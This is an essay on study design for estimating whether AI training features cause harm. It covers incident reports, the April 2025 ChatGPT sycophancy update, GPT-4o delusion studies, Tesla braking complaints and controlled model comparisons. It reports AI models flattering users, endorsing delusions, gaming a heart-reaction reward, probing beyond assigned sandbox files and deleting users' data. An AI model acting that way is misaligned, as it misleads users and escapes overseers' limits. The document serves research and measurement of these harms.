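Investigators can at least calculate how large an effect a rival explanation would require. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found 24% more posts, whereas earlier studies had found a decline. But in 2024 Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and started showing AI summaries above its search results, which could also have affected posting. To hide even an 8.3% decline, the smallest in the earlier studies of Reddit, machine-written posts and visitors from search engines would have had to raise posting by about 35% (1.24/0.917 = 1.35).

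The date of a change may also be unclear. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), the researchers could date an AI writing tool from its full launch or from the start of A/B testing, when some users already had it. They used the start of testing for their time series because otherwise a six-month gap would have separated "before" from "after". *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) tried two dates for Google's AI summaries. The estimated increase in Reddit comments was 10.1% using the US launch and 12.0% using the international expansion three months later. A result is more convincing if it holds for more than one possible date.

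### Adding an unchanged comparison group

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change over the same period in a group that did not get the new feature. For counts of reports, the natural form is a ratio of ratios:

$$\frac{\text{reports after} \div \text{reports before, changed group}}{\text{reports after} \div \text{reports before, comparison group}}$$

Suppose reports about an updated chatbot rise from 40 in the month before the update to 90 in the month after, while reports about a chatbot that did not change rise from 20 to 30. Reports grew by a factor of 2.25 for the first chatbot and 1.5 for the second. The ratio of these factors is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 2.95.

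The method suits incident data because a constant difference in reporting cancels out. If journalists always cover the first chatbot three times as thoroughly as the second, that triples its report count both before and after the update, and the ratio of ratios stays at 1.5. Coverage biases the estimate only if it changes for one chatbot relative to the other. Similarly, the chatbots can differ in how much they are used, as long as use grows in the same proportion for both.

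The main assumption is that, without the update, reports about the two chatbots would have followed parallel trends. Investigators have to decide whether "parallel" means growing by the same percentage or by the same number of reports. If both would have grown by 50%, the updated chatbot would have had 60 reports without the update, so the update added 30. If both would have gained ten reports, it would have had 50, so the update added 40. Similar trends before the update make the assumption more plausible but can't prove it, because something else could affect one chatbot just as the update comes out.

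The petition study shows why a comparison group is worth including. After A/B testing began, the trend in petitions' outcomes seemed to improve in countries that got the AI tool, but it also improved in countries that did not. An analyst with a time series from only the first group would have credited the tool with the improvement.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the ChatGPT update and describes the training. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for up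 to five days, but the period when all users had it in its original form lasted only two or three.

During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

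Few training features have such a clear public description and date, but the same update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI suspects that changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused the problem in combination. Suppose 5% of answers are sycophantic with neither the new reward nor the new memory, 6% with either one alone, and 12% with both. The reward then raises sycophancy by a factor of 1.2 without the new memory and 2 with it. A before-and-after comparison would find a factor of 2.4 (12/5), the combined effect of both changes. To separate them, OpenAI would have to test versions of the model that have only one of the changes.

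The older version may also have been trained with the feature. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, mentions user ratings as a normal part of how the company trains its models. If so, the two versions differ in how much reward came from user ratings, not in whether any did.

OpenAI had run an A/B test with a small number of users before the launch. This is a better design than a before-and-after comparison, since both groups use ChatGPT in the same week. But the test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and users liked the new version. OpenAI had trained the model to earn good ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that it was safe. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

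### Why incident reports can hardly test four days

Suppose ChatGPT normally generates one serious incident report a week. The expected number in four days is then 4/7, or about 0.57. If the update doubled the harm rate, the expected number would be 1.14, only about 0.6 more. The probability of no reports would be 56% if the update left the rate unchanged and 32% if it doubled the rate.

If investigators treated three or more reports as evidence of harm, they would raise a false alarm in only 2% of cases but miss a real doubling of the harm rate 89% of the time. The update would have to multiply the harm rate by about 7.5 to give an 80% chance of three or more reports. If there were instead about 20 reports in a normal week, a study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

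Delays in reporting make this harder. If investigators sort reports by publication date, and the 0.6 extra reports appear evenly over the next six months, they add only about 0.02 a week to a background of one a week. Sorting by conversation date solves this problem, but recent conversations have had less time to produce a report. If half of all reports arrive within six months, and investigators stop collecting six months after the update, they will have half the reports from the week of the update but a larger share of those from a year earlier. They can correct for this by counting only reports that arrived within a fixed period after the harm, such as six months. However, some harms, like the Florida State University shooting, take longer than that to surface.

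Publicity biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Once people knew that ChatGPT had been unusually flattering in late April, lawyers and journalists had a reason to look for conversations from those days. If they found twice the usual share of harms, the number of reports would double even if the harm rate had not changed. A comparison with another chatbot would not remove this error, because the publicity was about ChatGPT.

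Harms that build up slowly are the hardest to detect. Suppose a user's risk of becoming delusional accumulates evenly over 60 days of heavy use, and the update doubles the daily risk on four of those days. The total risk rises by 4/60, or about 7%. Almost everyone harmed would also have used other versions for weeks, so nobody could tell which version was responsible.

Conversations would provide far better evidence than incident reports. If OpenAI drew 500 conversations from the days before the update and 500 from the days when everyone had it, graders who did not know the dates might find serious sycophancy in 25 of the earlier conversations and 50 of the later ones. The later rate would then be 2 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.2. Two of the days when everyone had the update fell on a weekend, when people may talk about different things, so the earlier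 conversations should come from the same days of the week. The withdrawal of the update provides a further check. If the rate rose on April 25 and fell back after April 28, a gradual trend or a change in who uses ChatGPT would be an unlikely explanation.

### People who kept GPT-4o

The update was one of several versions of GPT-4o. When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o but soon restored it for paying subscribers who asked for it. OpenAI then announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026; *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Developers could still use the model through the API, which lets other software send it requests.

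For about six months, some people used GPT-4o while most used newer models. A study of this period could compare harms in the two groups during the same weeks, under the same news coverage. But the people who kept GPT-4o had chosen it. OpenAI said that some needed it for creative work and preferred its style, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had become attached to it.

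Suppose 20% of those who kept GPT-4o use it as a companion, compared with 2% of other users, and companion users have ten times the harm rate of everyone else, whichever model they use. People who kept GPT-4o would then have 2.4 times the harm rate of other users even if the model made no difference. Comparing companion users only with each other would remove most of this error. But the people who pleaded for the old model's return may be more dependent than other companion users in ways the logs don't record.

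According to The Decoder, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day by early 2026. If ChatGPT as a whole generated one serious report a week, 0.1% of its users would generate one about every 19 years at the average rate per user.

The retirement affected everyone who still used GPT-4o, whatever they preferred, so investigators could avoid the problem of choice by following the same people before and after it. But losing the model might itself upset them. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) fits an interrupted time series to posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, around the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It measures the mood and topics of the posts, not harm. Even if it measured harm, a rise after that date could come from GPT-5's answers or from grief over GPT-4o.

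OpenAI also kept changing GPT-5 after its release. A study lasting several weeks could still estimate the average effect of the versions people received, but it could not link that effect to a particular change in training unless OpenAI disclosed which version answered each user. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) goes too far in arguing that these undocumented changes made any study of that length infeasible, and it uses only 150 social media posts from August 8 and 9.

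### Studies that compare ChatGPT versions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is a case series, which describes people with a harm but has no comparison group. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and others had told their stories to the press. *DelusionEval*, a follow-up study by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), reports that 89.5% of the chatbot messages in this collection involved GPT-4o and 10.5% GPT-5.

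GPT-4o may account for so many of the messages because it was ChatGPT's default model for over a year. If similar people who came to no harm also got 89.5% of their messages from GPT-4o over the same months, the odds ratio would be 1. The collection also covers few people, with an average of more than 20,000 messages each, so one person's habits can shift the percentages.

Moore and colleagues removed the differences between users by giving every model the same conversations. They took 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs, stopped at each message from the user, and had each model write the next reply. They used a language model to grade the replies. Delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's false belief, appeared in about 50% of GPT-4o's replies, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 16% for the newer GPT-5.4. A study that used release date as a stand-in for safer training would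 therefore have wrongly treated GPT-4o as safer than GPT-4 Turbo.

In the original logs, 86% of the chatbots' replies were delusional by the same standard. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when it answered the same messages again, only 50% of its replies were delusional. Moore and colleagues expected this drop because they had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. Much of that behavior was due to chance and did not recur. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies is 0.18 times the rate in the original logs, but 0.31 times the rate for the rerun GPT-4o.

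Even 0.31 may be too favorable to GPT-5.4. The excerpts come mostly from conversations where GPT-4o went wrong, so they mostly leave out cases where GPT-5.4 would fail and GPT-4o would not. On the other hand, each conversation continued with the original reply, so a model whose early reply might have talked a user out of a delusion got no credit for preventing what followed.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues used a language model to simulate users with conspiracy theories, mania or strange scientific ideas in 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ran 14 scenarios through both ChatGPT's chat interface and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behavior per turn as GPT-5, including flattery and bad advice.

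The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 was about sixfold or more through the API, because GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as in the chat interface and GPT-5 behaved better. A researcher who tested only the API would have greatly overestimated the difference that ordinary users saw. One API model's behavior also reversed within two months, though its name stayed the same. So even though GPT-4o remained available in the API after February 2026, researchers may not be able to test the version people used in 2025.

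The assistants who graded the chat conversations had also typed them in, so they knew which model was answering. Grades from a language model led to the same main results, so this bias is less likely to explain them. Both studies support the view that GPT-4o encouraged delusions more than later versions did. But they compare replies rather than injuries, and the versions differ in many ways besides the use of ratings as a reward.

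### Complaints about Tesla's braking

Phantom braking is when a car slows suddenly with nothing in its way. Tesla's driver aids had relied on cameras and a forward radar. According to Electrek, Tesla announced that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar starting with May 2021 deliveries. Reuters' *Tesla loses U.S. designation for some advanced safety features* (2021) reported that, according to NHTSA, the change applied to cars produced from April 27.

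The complaints came later. The first two rows below are from The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in 'phantom braking'* (2022), and the third is from a follow-up article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022).

| Period | Complaints to NHTSA | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months up to the end of October 2021 | 34 | 0.4 |
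| November 2021 to January 2022 | 107 | 8 |
| Two weeks after the Post's article in early February 2022 | About 250 | 125 |

Complaints per week rose 15-fold after the article. The number of cars without radar can't have grown nearly that fast in two weeks, and it is hard to think of a fault that would appear in so many cars just as the article did. Most of the increase must be stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than more harm.

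The first increase, about 23-fold, is harder to explain. Growth in the number of cars accounts for some of it. If Tesla delivered cars without radar at a steady pace from May, the average number on the road between November and January was 2.5 times the average between May and October. Even if all 34 earlier complaints fell in those six months, complaints per month rose by a factor of 6.3, so that growth leaves a factor of at least 2.5 unexplained.

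Publicity could explain the rest of the rise in complaints. On October 23, 2021, Tesla released faulty software that caused false emergency braking, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*. The recall covered only 11,704 cars in an early-access program, as Claims Journal reported, and Tesla uninstalled the software quickly. The software can't have caused months of braking in other cars, but news of it may have prompted their owners to complain. Electrek (2022) says it also published an article that November about a "serious phantom braking problem". Tesla North's *Tesla ‘Phantom Braking’ Complaints to NHTSA Have Increased Lately* (2022) gives 51 complaints for November, which leaves an average of 28 a month for December and January. Complaints fell while the number of cars without radar kept growing, which fits a burst of publicity better than a steady effect of the missing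 radar.

The number of complaints also depends on the definition. NHTSA opened an investigation on February 16, 2022, with 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, and had 758 by May 4 (NHTSA, 2022). KGW's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ could endanger drivers and those following them* later counted another 815 for the same cars, or 1,573 in all. NHTSA ended the investigation in June 2026 with 1,182, perhaps because it counted only braking while cruise control or a related system was on, and treated automatic emergency braking separately. Tesla had received 25,731 complaints, about 22 times the agency's final count.

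### Using the build date

Tesla removed radar only from new cars, so cars built just before April 27, 2021 make a good comparison group for cars built just after. They are the same models, nearly the same age, and were on the road during the same news coverage. Suppose Tesla built 50,000 cars in the weeks before the change and 50,000 in the weeks after, and in the following year 20 owners in the first group and 60 in the second complained, a ratio of 3. If publicity had made every owner five times as likely to complain, the counts would have been 100 and 300, and the ratio would still have been 3.

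This works only if publicity affects both groups equally, and here it probably did not. News stories named the missing radar as a possible cause. Owners of the new cars had heard about it earlier, because Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from cars built after April 27, as Krisher (2021) reported that May. Suppose both groups' cars brake equally often and 20 owners in each group would normally complain. If publicity multiplies complaints by five among owners without radar and by two among the others, the counts are 100 and 40, and the missing radar appears to raise the rate by a factor of 2.5. Investigators can check for this by comparing the ratio of the two groups' complaints before and after a major article. In the example, the ratio would rise from 1 to 2.5 without any change in the cars.

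The groups differed in other ways. According to Engadget's *NHTSA pulls driver assist designations for 'Tesla Vision' cars*, Tesla at first limited Autosteer in the new cars to 75 mph and set a longer following distance. Those limits could have reduced phantom braking and hidden part of the effect of removing radar. Electrek noted that owners of older cars were also reporting more phantom braking, especially after a software update in May 2021. If new software also made the older cars worse, comparing by build date would underestimate the effect of removing radar.

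Model year is a poor substitute for build date. NHTSA's investigation covered all 2021 cars, including those Tesla built with radar before the end of April. Complaints include the car's identification number, so NHTSA and Tesla could separate the two groups, but the published totals combine them.

Investigators should also count miles driven with the system on. In the interview study *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla drivers linked harsh braking to the switch from radar to cameras, and one stopped using the system for about a month after a scare. If such experiences led owners of cars without radar to use the system less, complaints per car would understate the rate per mile of use.

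A later software update made a true difference-in-differences study possible. In August 2022 Tesla started switching some older cars with radar, including the Model Y, to cameras only (McDee, 2022, *Tesla Vision update rolls out to older models, radar plans are binned*). Those cars have a period before and after the change, and Model Y cars built without radar could serve as the comparison group. If the missing radar caused phantom braking, the rate should have risen in the older cars relative to the newer ones. The comparison would be strongest with braking events recorded by the cars, since owners might not know about the update and publicity can't change what a car records.

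NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla for much of the necessary information, including each car's build date, latest mileage and software version, and the mileage, software and loss of speed at each reported event. Its closing summary reports that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the switch to cameras. The summary gives no rates for cars with and without radar, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether publicity could explain it.

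The summary also notes that complaints to the agency coincided with the recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. Tesla released software in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, yet NHTSA received about 400 more complaints between mid-February and early May. Many could have been late reports of earlier events, so they don't show that the software failed. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, possibly because of better software, fading interest or both.

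NHTSA closed the case without requiring any action because it had identified no collisions and considered the demonstrated hazard low. It added that closing the case did not mean that no defect exists. KGW describes crashes after sudden braking, including an eight-car pile-up in San Francisco, but the San Francisco crash involved a Model S, which the investigation did not cover.

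## A cohort of 200 AI agents and the problem of few models

NHTSA learned of a Tesla braking fault only when an owner noticed it and complained. Researchers who run AI systems themselves can record everything the systems do. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, the public health researchers Shu Jiang and Graham Colditz did this with 200 AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. They studied whether agents that open files they don't need are more likely to go beyond their assignment. Their data can show this, but not whether a training feature raises the harm rate, because the 200 agents ran on only nine models.

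### What the agents did

The nine models came from five developers. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order, for a total of 3,600 task runs. Jiang and Colditz told the agents which files each task needed and that the other files were not part of the task, but did not forbid opening them. They defined curiosity as opening an unneeded file in the task folder, and probing as going beyond the assignment, for example by looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine's settings or trying something the environment blocked.

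Curiosity occurred in 834 tasks (23%) and probing in 641 (18%). Of the 200 agents, 110 were curious at least once and 72 probed at least once.

Jiang and Colditz used the order of the commands to establish whether curiosity or probing came first. They counted an agent as curious only after it had opened an unneeded file, and they stopped following each task at the first act of probing. This avoids the immortal time bias that affected the Autosteer data. They also adjusted for the model, the task and the number of commands so far, since an agent that has run more commands has had more chances both to open an unneeded file and to probe. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for an agent that had been curious earlier in the same task as for one that had never been curious (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55).

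If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid an estimated 25% of the probing (5% to 38%), or about 160 of the 641 cases. A ratio of about 2 means that half of the probing that follows curiosity would have happened anyway. If half of all probing follows curiosity, a quarter of all probing is therefore preventable.

But curiosity may not be the cause. An agent that gets stuck might search for clues both inside and outside its folder, and blocking the unneeded files would not stop it from looking elsewhere. Blocking them could even raise the count, because trying to open a blocked file counts as probing. Jiang and Colditz acknowledge they can't rule out unmeasured confounding.

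### What complete logs add

In this cohort the amount of use is known exactly, and no agent dropped out. The logs contain every command, so they include the probing whether or not anyone noticed or reported it. Much of it probably did no damage and would never have reached an incident database.

Jiang and Colditz also applied the same written rules to every log. This brings the reporting ratio close to 1, provided the rules detect probing equally well for every model. A separate language model's labels for probing matched those from the rules on 98.4% of tasks. A human reviewer agreed with the rules on all 50 tasks in a random sample, though a sample of that size is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

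This control required an artificial setting. The agents analyzed epidemiological data in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment built for the study, with unneeded files in their folders. Agents that book travel or edit a company's software have different tools, instructions and incentives to probe, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often those agents probe. Probing is also not the same as harm, since listing the contents of another folder counts as probing. Jiang and Colditz present their results as a demonstration of what the design can estimate, not of how deployed agents behave.

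### Why adjusting for the model hides a training feature

Suppose some of the nine models had a reward based on user ratings and the others did not. An analyst might add this feature to the statistical model. Leaving out the terms for the task and the number of commands, the equation would be

$$\text{log odds of probing} = a_{\text{model}} + b \times \text{curious} + c \times \text{feature}$$

where *a* is a separate baseline for each model, and "curious" and "feature" are each 1 or 0. Some agents on a model are curious and others are not, so the analyst can estimate *b* by comparing agents that share a model. No such comparison exists for the feature, because all the agents on a model have it or none do.

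The analyst could add 1 to *c* and subtract 1 from the baseline of every model with the feature without changing any prediction. The data therefore fit equally well whether the feature makes probing more common, makes it less common or has no effect, and even a million more tasks would not change this.

Once the separate baselines are removed, *c* can be estimated, but only by comparing models with each other. Any other difference between the models could then confound the estimate. Its precision also depends mainly on the number of models rather than the number of agents.

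### How much 200 agents are worth

Agents on the same model tend to behave alike, which statisticians call clustering. Once investigators have watched 20 agents on one model, they learn less from another agent on that model than from one on a new model. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), measures this similarity as the share of the total variation that lies between models. At 0, agents that share a model are no more alike than any others, and at 1 they are identical.

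The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation for clusters of equal size, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective sample} = \frac{\text{number of agents}}{\text{design effect}}$$

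Here *m* is the number of agents per model, about 22. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is about 5.2. For a comparison between models, the 200 agents then give as much information as about 38 unrelated ones (the effective sample), and the confidence interval is about 2.3 times (√5.2) as wide as it would be with 200 unrelated agents.

The 0.2 is an assumption, and there are signs in the study that ρ could be higher. In a second cohort, Jiang and Colditz gave 20 tasks each to 106 agents running on the same nine models, and 30% of the answers were wrong or missing. If the answers were unrelated, exactly one agent would be right in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). For pairs of agents on the same model doing the same task, the figure was 19%. That implies a correlation of about 0.55 (1 − 0.19/0.42), although part of this is because some tasks are hard for every model.

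Probing in the main cohort was also very uneven. The 72 agents that probed did so in an average of 9 of their 18 tasks, and the other 128 never probed. If every task had carried the same independent 18% chance of probing, only about 6 of the 200 agents would never have probed. One possible explanation is that agents on three of the models probed in half their tasks and agents on the other six never did. In that extreme case, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be nine. Differences between agents on the same model could also explain the pattern.

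Values like these are not unusual in AI research. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, reports a ρ of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt, had an effective sample size of 407.

Adding agents to the same nine models hardly helps:

| Models | Agents per model | Total agents | Design effect (ρ = 0.2) | Effective sample |
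|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 | 200 | 5.2 | 38 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 20.8 | 43 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 200.8 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 1.6 | 125 |

As the number of agents per model grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of models divided by ρ, here 9/0.2, or 45. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes the same limit in medicine. In one of its examples, a trial of support for breastfeeding mothers could recruit more women but had only 40 teams of midwives to assign.

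The ceiling limits how small an effect a study can detect. In the cohort, 36% of agents probed at least once. Suppose about half of the agents have the feature, and investigators want an 80% chance of detecting its effect on that percentage. With 200 unrelated agents, the feature would have to change the percentage by about 19 points. With 200 agents on nine models, it would have to change it by about 44 points, and even unlimited agents on those models would only reduce this to about 40. The figures for nine models are optimistic, because the standard formulas work poorly with so few clusters.

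Clustering by model does not weaken the result for curiosity in the same way, because that result compares agents on the same model. *Who Gets Named* similarly notes that comparing models within each prompt made its estimates more precise, because every model answered the same prompts, so dividing by a design effect would have been a mistake. A study of a training feature would get the same benefit if it could compare versions of one model with and without the feature.

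### Features that come together

Developers reuse their methods, so training features tend to arrive in bundles. In this invented example, the nine models differ in two features:

| Developer | Models | Reward based on user ratings | Training on day-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2 | No | No |
| D | 2 | No | No |
| E | 1 | No | Yes |

If the agents of A and B probe more than those of C and D, either feature could be responsible. Only developer E's model has one feature without the other, so without it no statistical method could separate their effects. If E's agents probe often, the analysis will attribute the probing to the day-long tasks, but E's model may also be smaller, newer or trained on different text. Any conclusion about which feature is responsible would depend on that one model, however many agents ran on it.

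With nine models, an analyst can estimate at most a baseline and the effects of eight features. An analyst who estimates all eight effects cannot also estimate how much models differ by chance.

Chance is a problem even with a single feature. Suppose four of the nine models have it, and those four have the four highest rates of probing. This would happen once in 126 times if the order of the models were random, so it is fairly strong evidence that models with the feature probe more. If only one model has the feature, it would have the highest rate by chance once in nine times. Adding more agents can establish that this model probes most, but not that the feature is the reason.

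Researchers could study more models, but many new models are revisions of older ones and share most of their training with them. Fifty models from five developers may therefore provide much less information than the table above suggests.

### Training models that differ in one feature

A developer or researcher can avoid these problems by training two versions of a model identically except for one feature. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, making the style warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and compared each model's errors before and after.

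The rate of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, which is below the paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%. When the user's message included a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

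Any further training might damage a model, whatever the style. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore retrained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 13-point decrease to a 3-point increase, so retraining alone doesn't explain the damage. The control was imperfect for GPT-4o, because they had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments at each step. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

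According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the researchers evaluated more than 400,000 responses. But they had only five pairs of models, each compared before and after warmth training, to test whether the training harms models in general. Comparing each model with itself cancels out differences between models, and all five got worse. If warmth training were equally likely to raise or lower a model's error rate, all five would get worse about once in 32 times.

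Some features affect training from the start, so experiments on them are expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful choice. The ordinary model chose the harmful option 45% of the time, compared with 51% for the model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly and 9% for the model trained on extra documents about AI behaving well.

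Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialized AI chip, and Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition. Their error bars show how much the results varied across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across repeated training runs. Chance variation between training runs might therefore explain the difference between 45% and 51%, though a fall from 45% to 9% is much harder to explain that way.

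### Assigning users to versions at random

A controlled pair of models still has to be deployed to real users. If users choose their own version, the two groups will differ, as they did when some subscribers kept GPT-4o. Assigning versions at random makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody has measured.

Meta has tested a feature very close to a reward based on user ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot, changing only the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) on a reward for answers likely to receive a heart emoji. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

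| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | | 9.7% more | 28% more |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often react with a heart at the end of a conversation, and the version with the highest weight on the new reward sometimes said goodbye for no reason. In Meta's internal scoring, both versions with the reward also did worse on helpfulness and safety than the version without it. But the test with real users did not measure harm. A similar test that did would provide much of what a study of this feature needs.

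Clustering matters here too, because Meta assigned users but the analysis treated every prompt as independent. A design effect above about 1.17 would make the 9.7% rise compatible with no effect, and a ρ of 0.02 would be enough for that if each user sent ten prompts. The 28% rise would remain incompatible with no effect up to a design effect of about 9. Meta trained only one model for each weight, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

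Other trials have measured outcomes closer to harm. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a randomized trial of different ChatGPT configurations that measured loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) scores emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. Questionnaires on these outcomes can reveal slow harms that incident reports tend to miss.

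A staged release is an easier way to make the comparison, since many developers already introduce new versions gradually. For example, a developer could give a new version to a random 5% of users in the first week, 25% in the second and everyone in the third. During the first two weeks, investigators could compare users with and without it under the same news coverage. If the developer instead started with volunteers or paying customers, the comparison would no longer be randomized.

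Random assignment does not separate the effects of features that arrive in the same version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven-day tests on randomly sampled users for eight successive versions of Meta's chatbots that play characters. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. But a new version could include both new training data and new reward models, so the tests measure their combined effect. Measuring them separately would require versions with only one change each, as it would have for ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

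### Why a laboratory effect is not a deployment rate

With simulated users, researchers can test harmful training without putting anyone at risk, but the results depend heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) rewarded 11 models for satisfying simulated users, training each model three times in each of three settings. Larger models learned less harmful behavior than smaller ones when acting as a life coach, but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice.

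The choice of model also matters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to write social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. With one training method, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for a Qwen model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for a Llama model. The Qwen increase is 189% in relative terms, but only about three more such posts per hundred.

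Laboratory tests also contain an unusual mix of users. In the experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. Suppose a model with the feature gives harmful advice to 40% of such users and 5% of others, while a model without it gives harmful advice to 5% of both. In the laboratory, the rates are 22.5% and 5%, a ratio of 4.5. If only 2% of real users reward harmful answers, the rates become 5.7% and 5%, and the ratio falls to 1.14. Neither the laboratory rate nor the rate ratio applies to real use, even though the feature has the same effect on each type of user in both settings.

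The error can also go the other way. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that real users may rarely combine an emotional disclosure with a factual question. If so, the tests overstate the problem. But companies that build companion chatbots may train them on more intimate conversations than the experiment used, which could make the effect larger. Later training can also reverse an effect. After Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same further training in following instructions, the model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly chose harmful options less often than the ordinary model.

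To predict how often a deployed system would give bad answers, investigators would need its error rate for each kind of conversation, measured on the finished product, and each kind's share of real use. The number of people harmed would also depend on how many users act on those answers.

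## A study plan for one training feature, worked with numbers

Developers can assign users to versions of a model at random, but regulators and outside researchers usually have to work from records of past use. The invented study below uses such records to compare coding agents, which write and change software. These agents sometimes destroy things by mistake. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The investigators want to know whether agents trained to finish tasks without asking for confirmation delete users' data more often than other agents.

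### Definitions to settle before sampling

Suppose a cloud platform for programmers offers coding agents based on eight models, four with the feature and four without. The investigators write down these definitions before they draw any sample:

| Item | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feature | In training, the developer rewarded the model for finishing tasks without asking the user to confirm its actions |
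| Outcome | The agent deletes data that the user wanted to keep |
| Source population | All sessions on the platform in which an agent could delete files |
| Period | January to June 2027 |
| Causal contrast | Deletions per session if every model had the feature, divided by deletions per session if developers had trained the same models without it |

Users can often switch confirmations off, however the model was trained. That switch is a deployment feature, so investigators can't tell from an agent's behavior whether it had the training feature. They need the developers' training records.

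The investigators must define the outcome without reference to confirmation. If they counted only deletions the agent made without asking, an agent that always asked could never produce a case, and the feature would look harmful by definition. So they count every unwanted deletion, including those the user approved by mistake.

They also have to choose between sessions and tasks as the measure of use. If agents that never stop to ask finish three tasks in a session and the others finish two, then 1.5 times as many deletions per session means the same number per task.

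The causal contrast compares the same models trained in two ways. The platform has eight different models, each trained in one way, so the investigators can only approximate this contrast by comparing sessions that are as similar as possible.

### Four ways to sample

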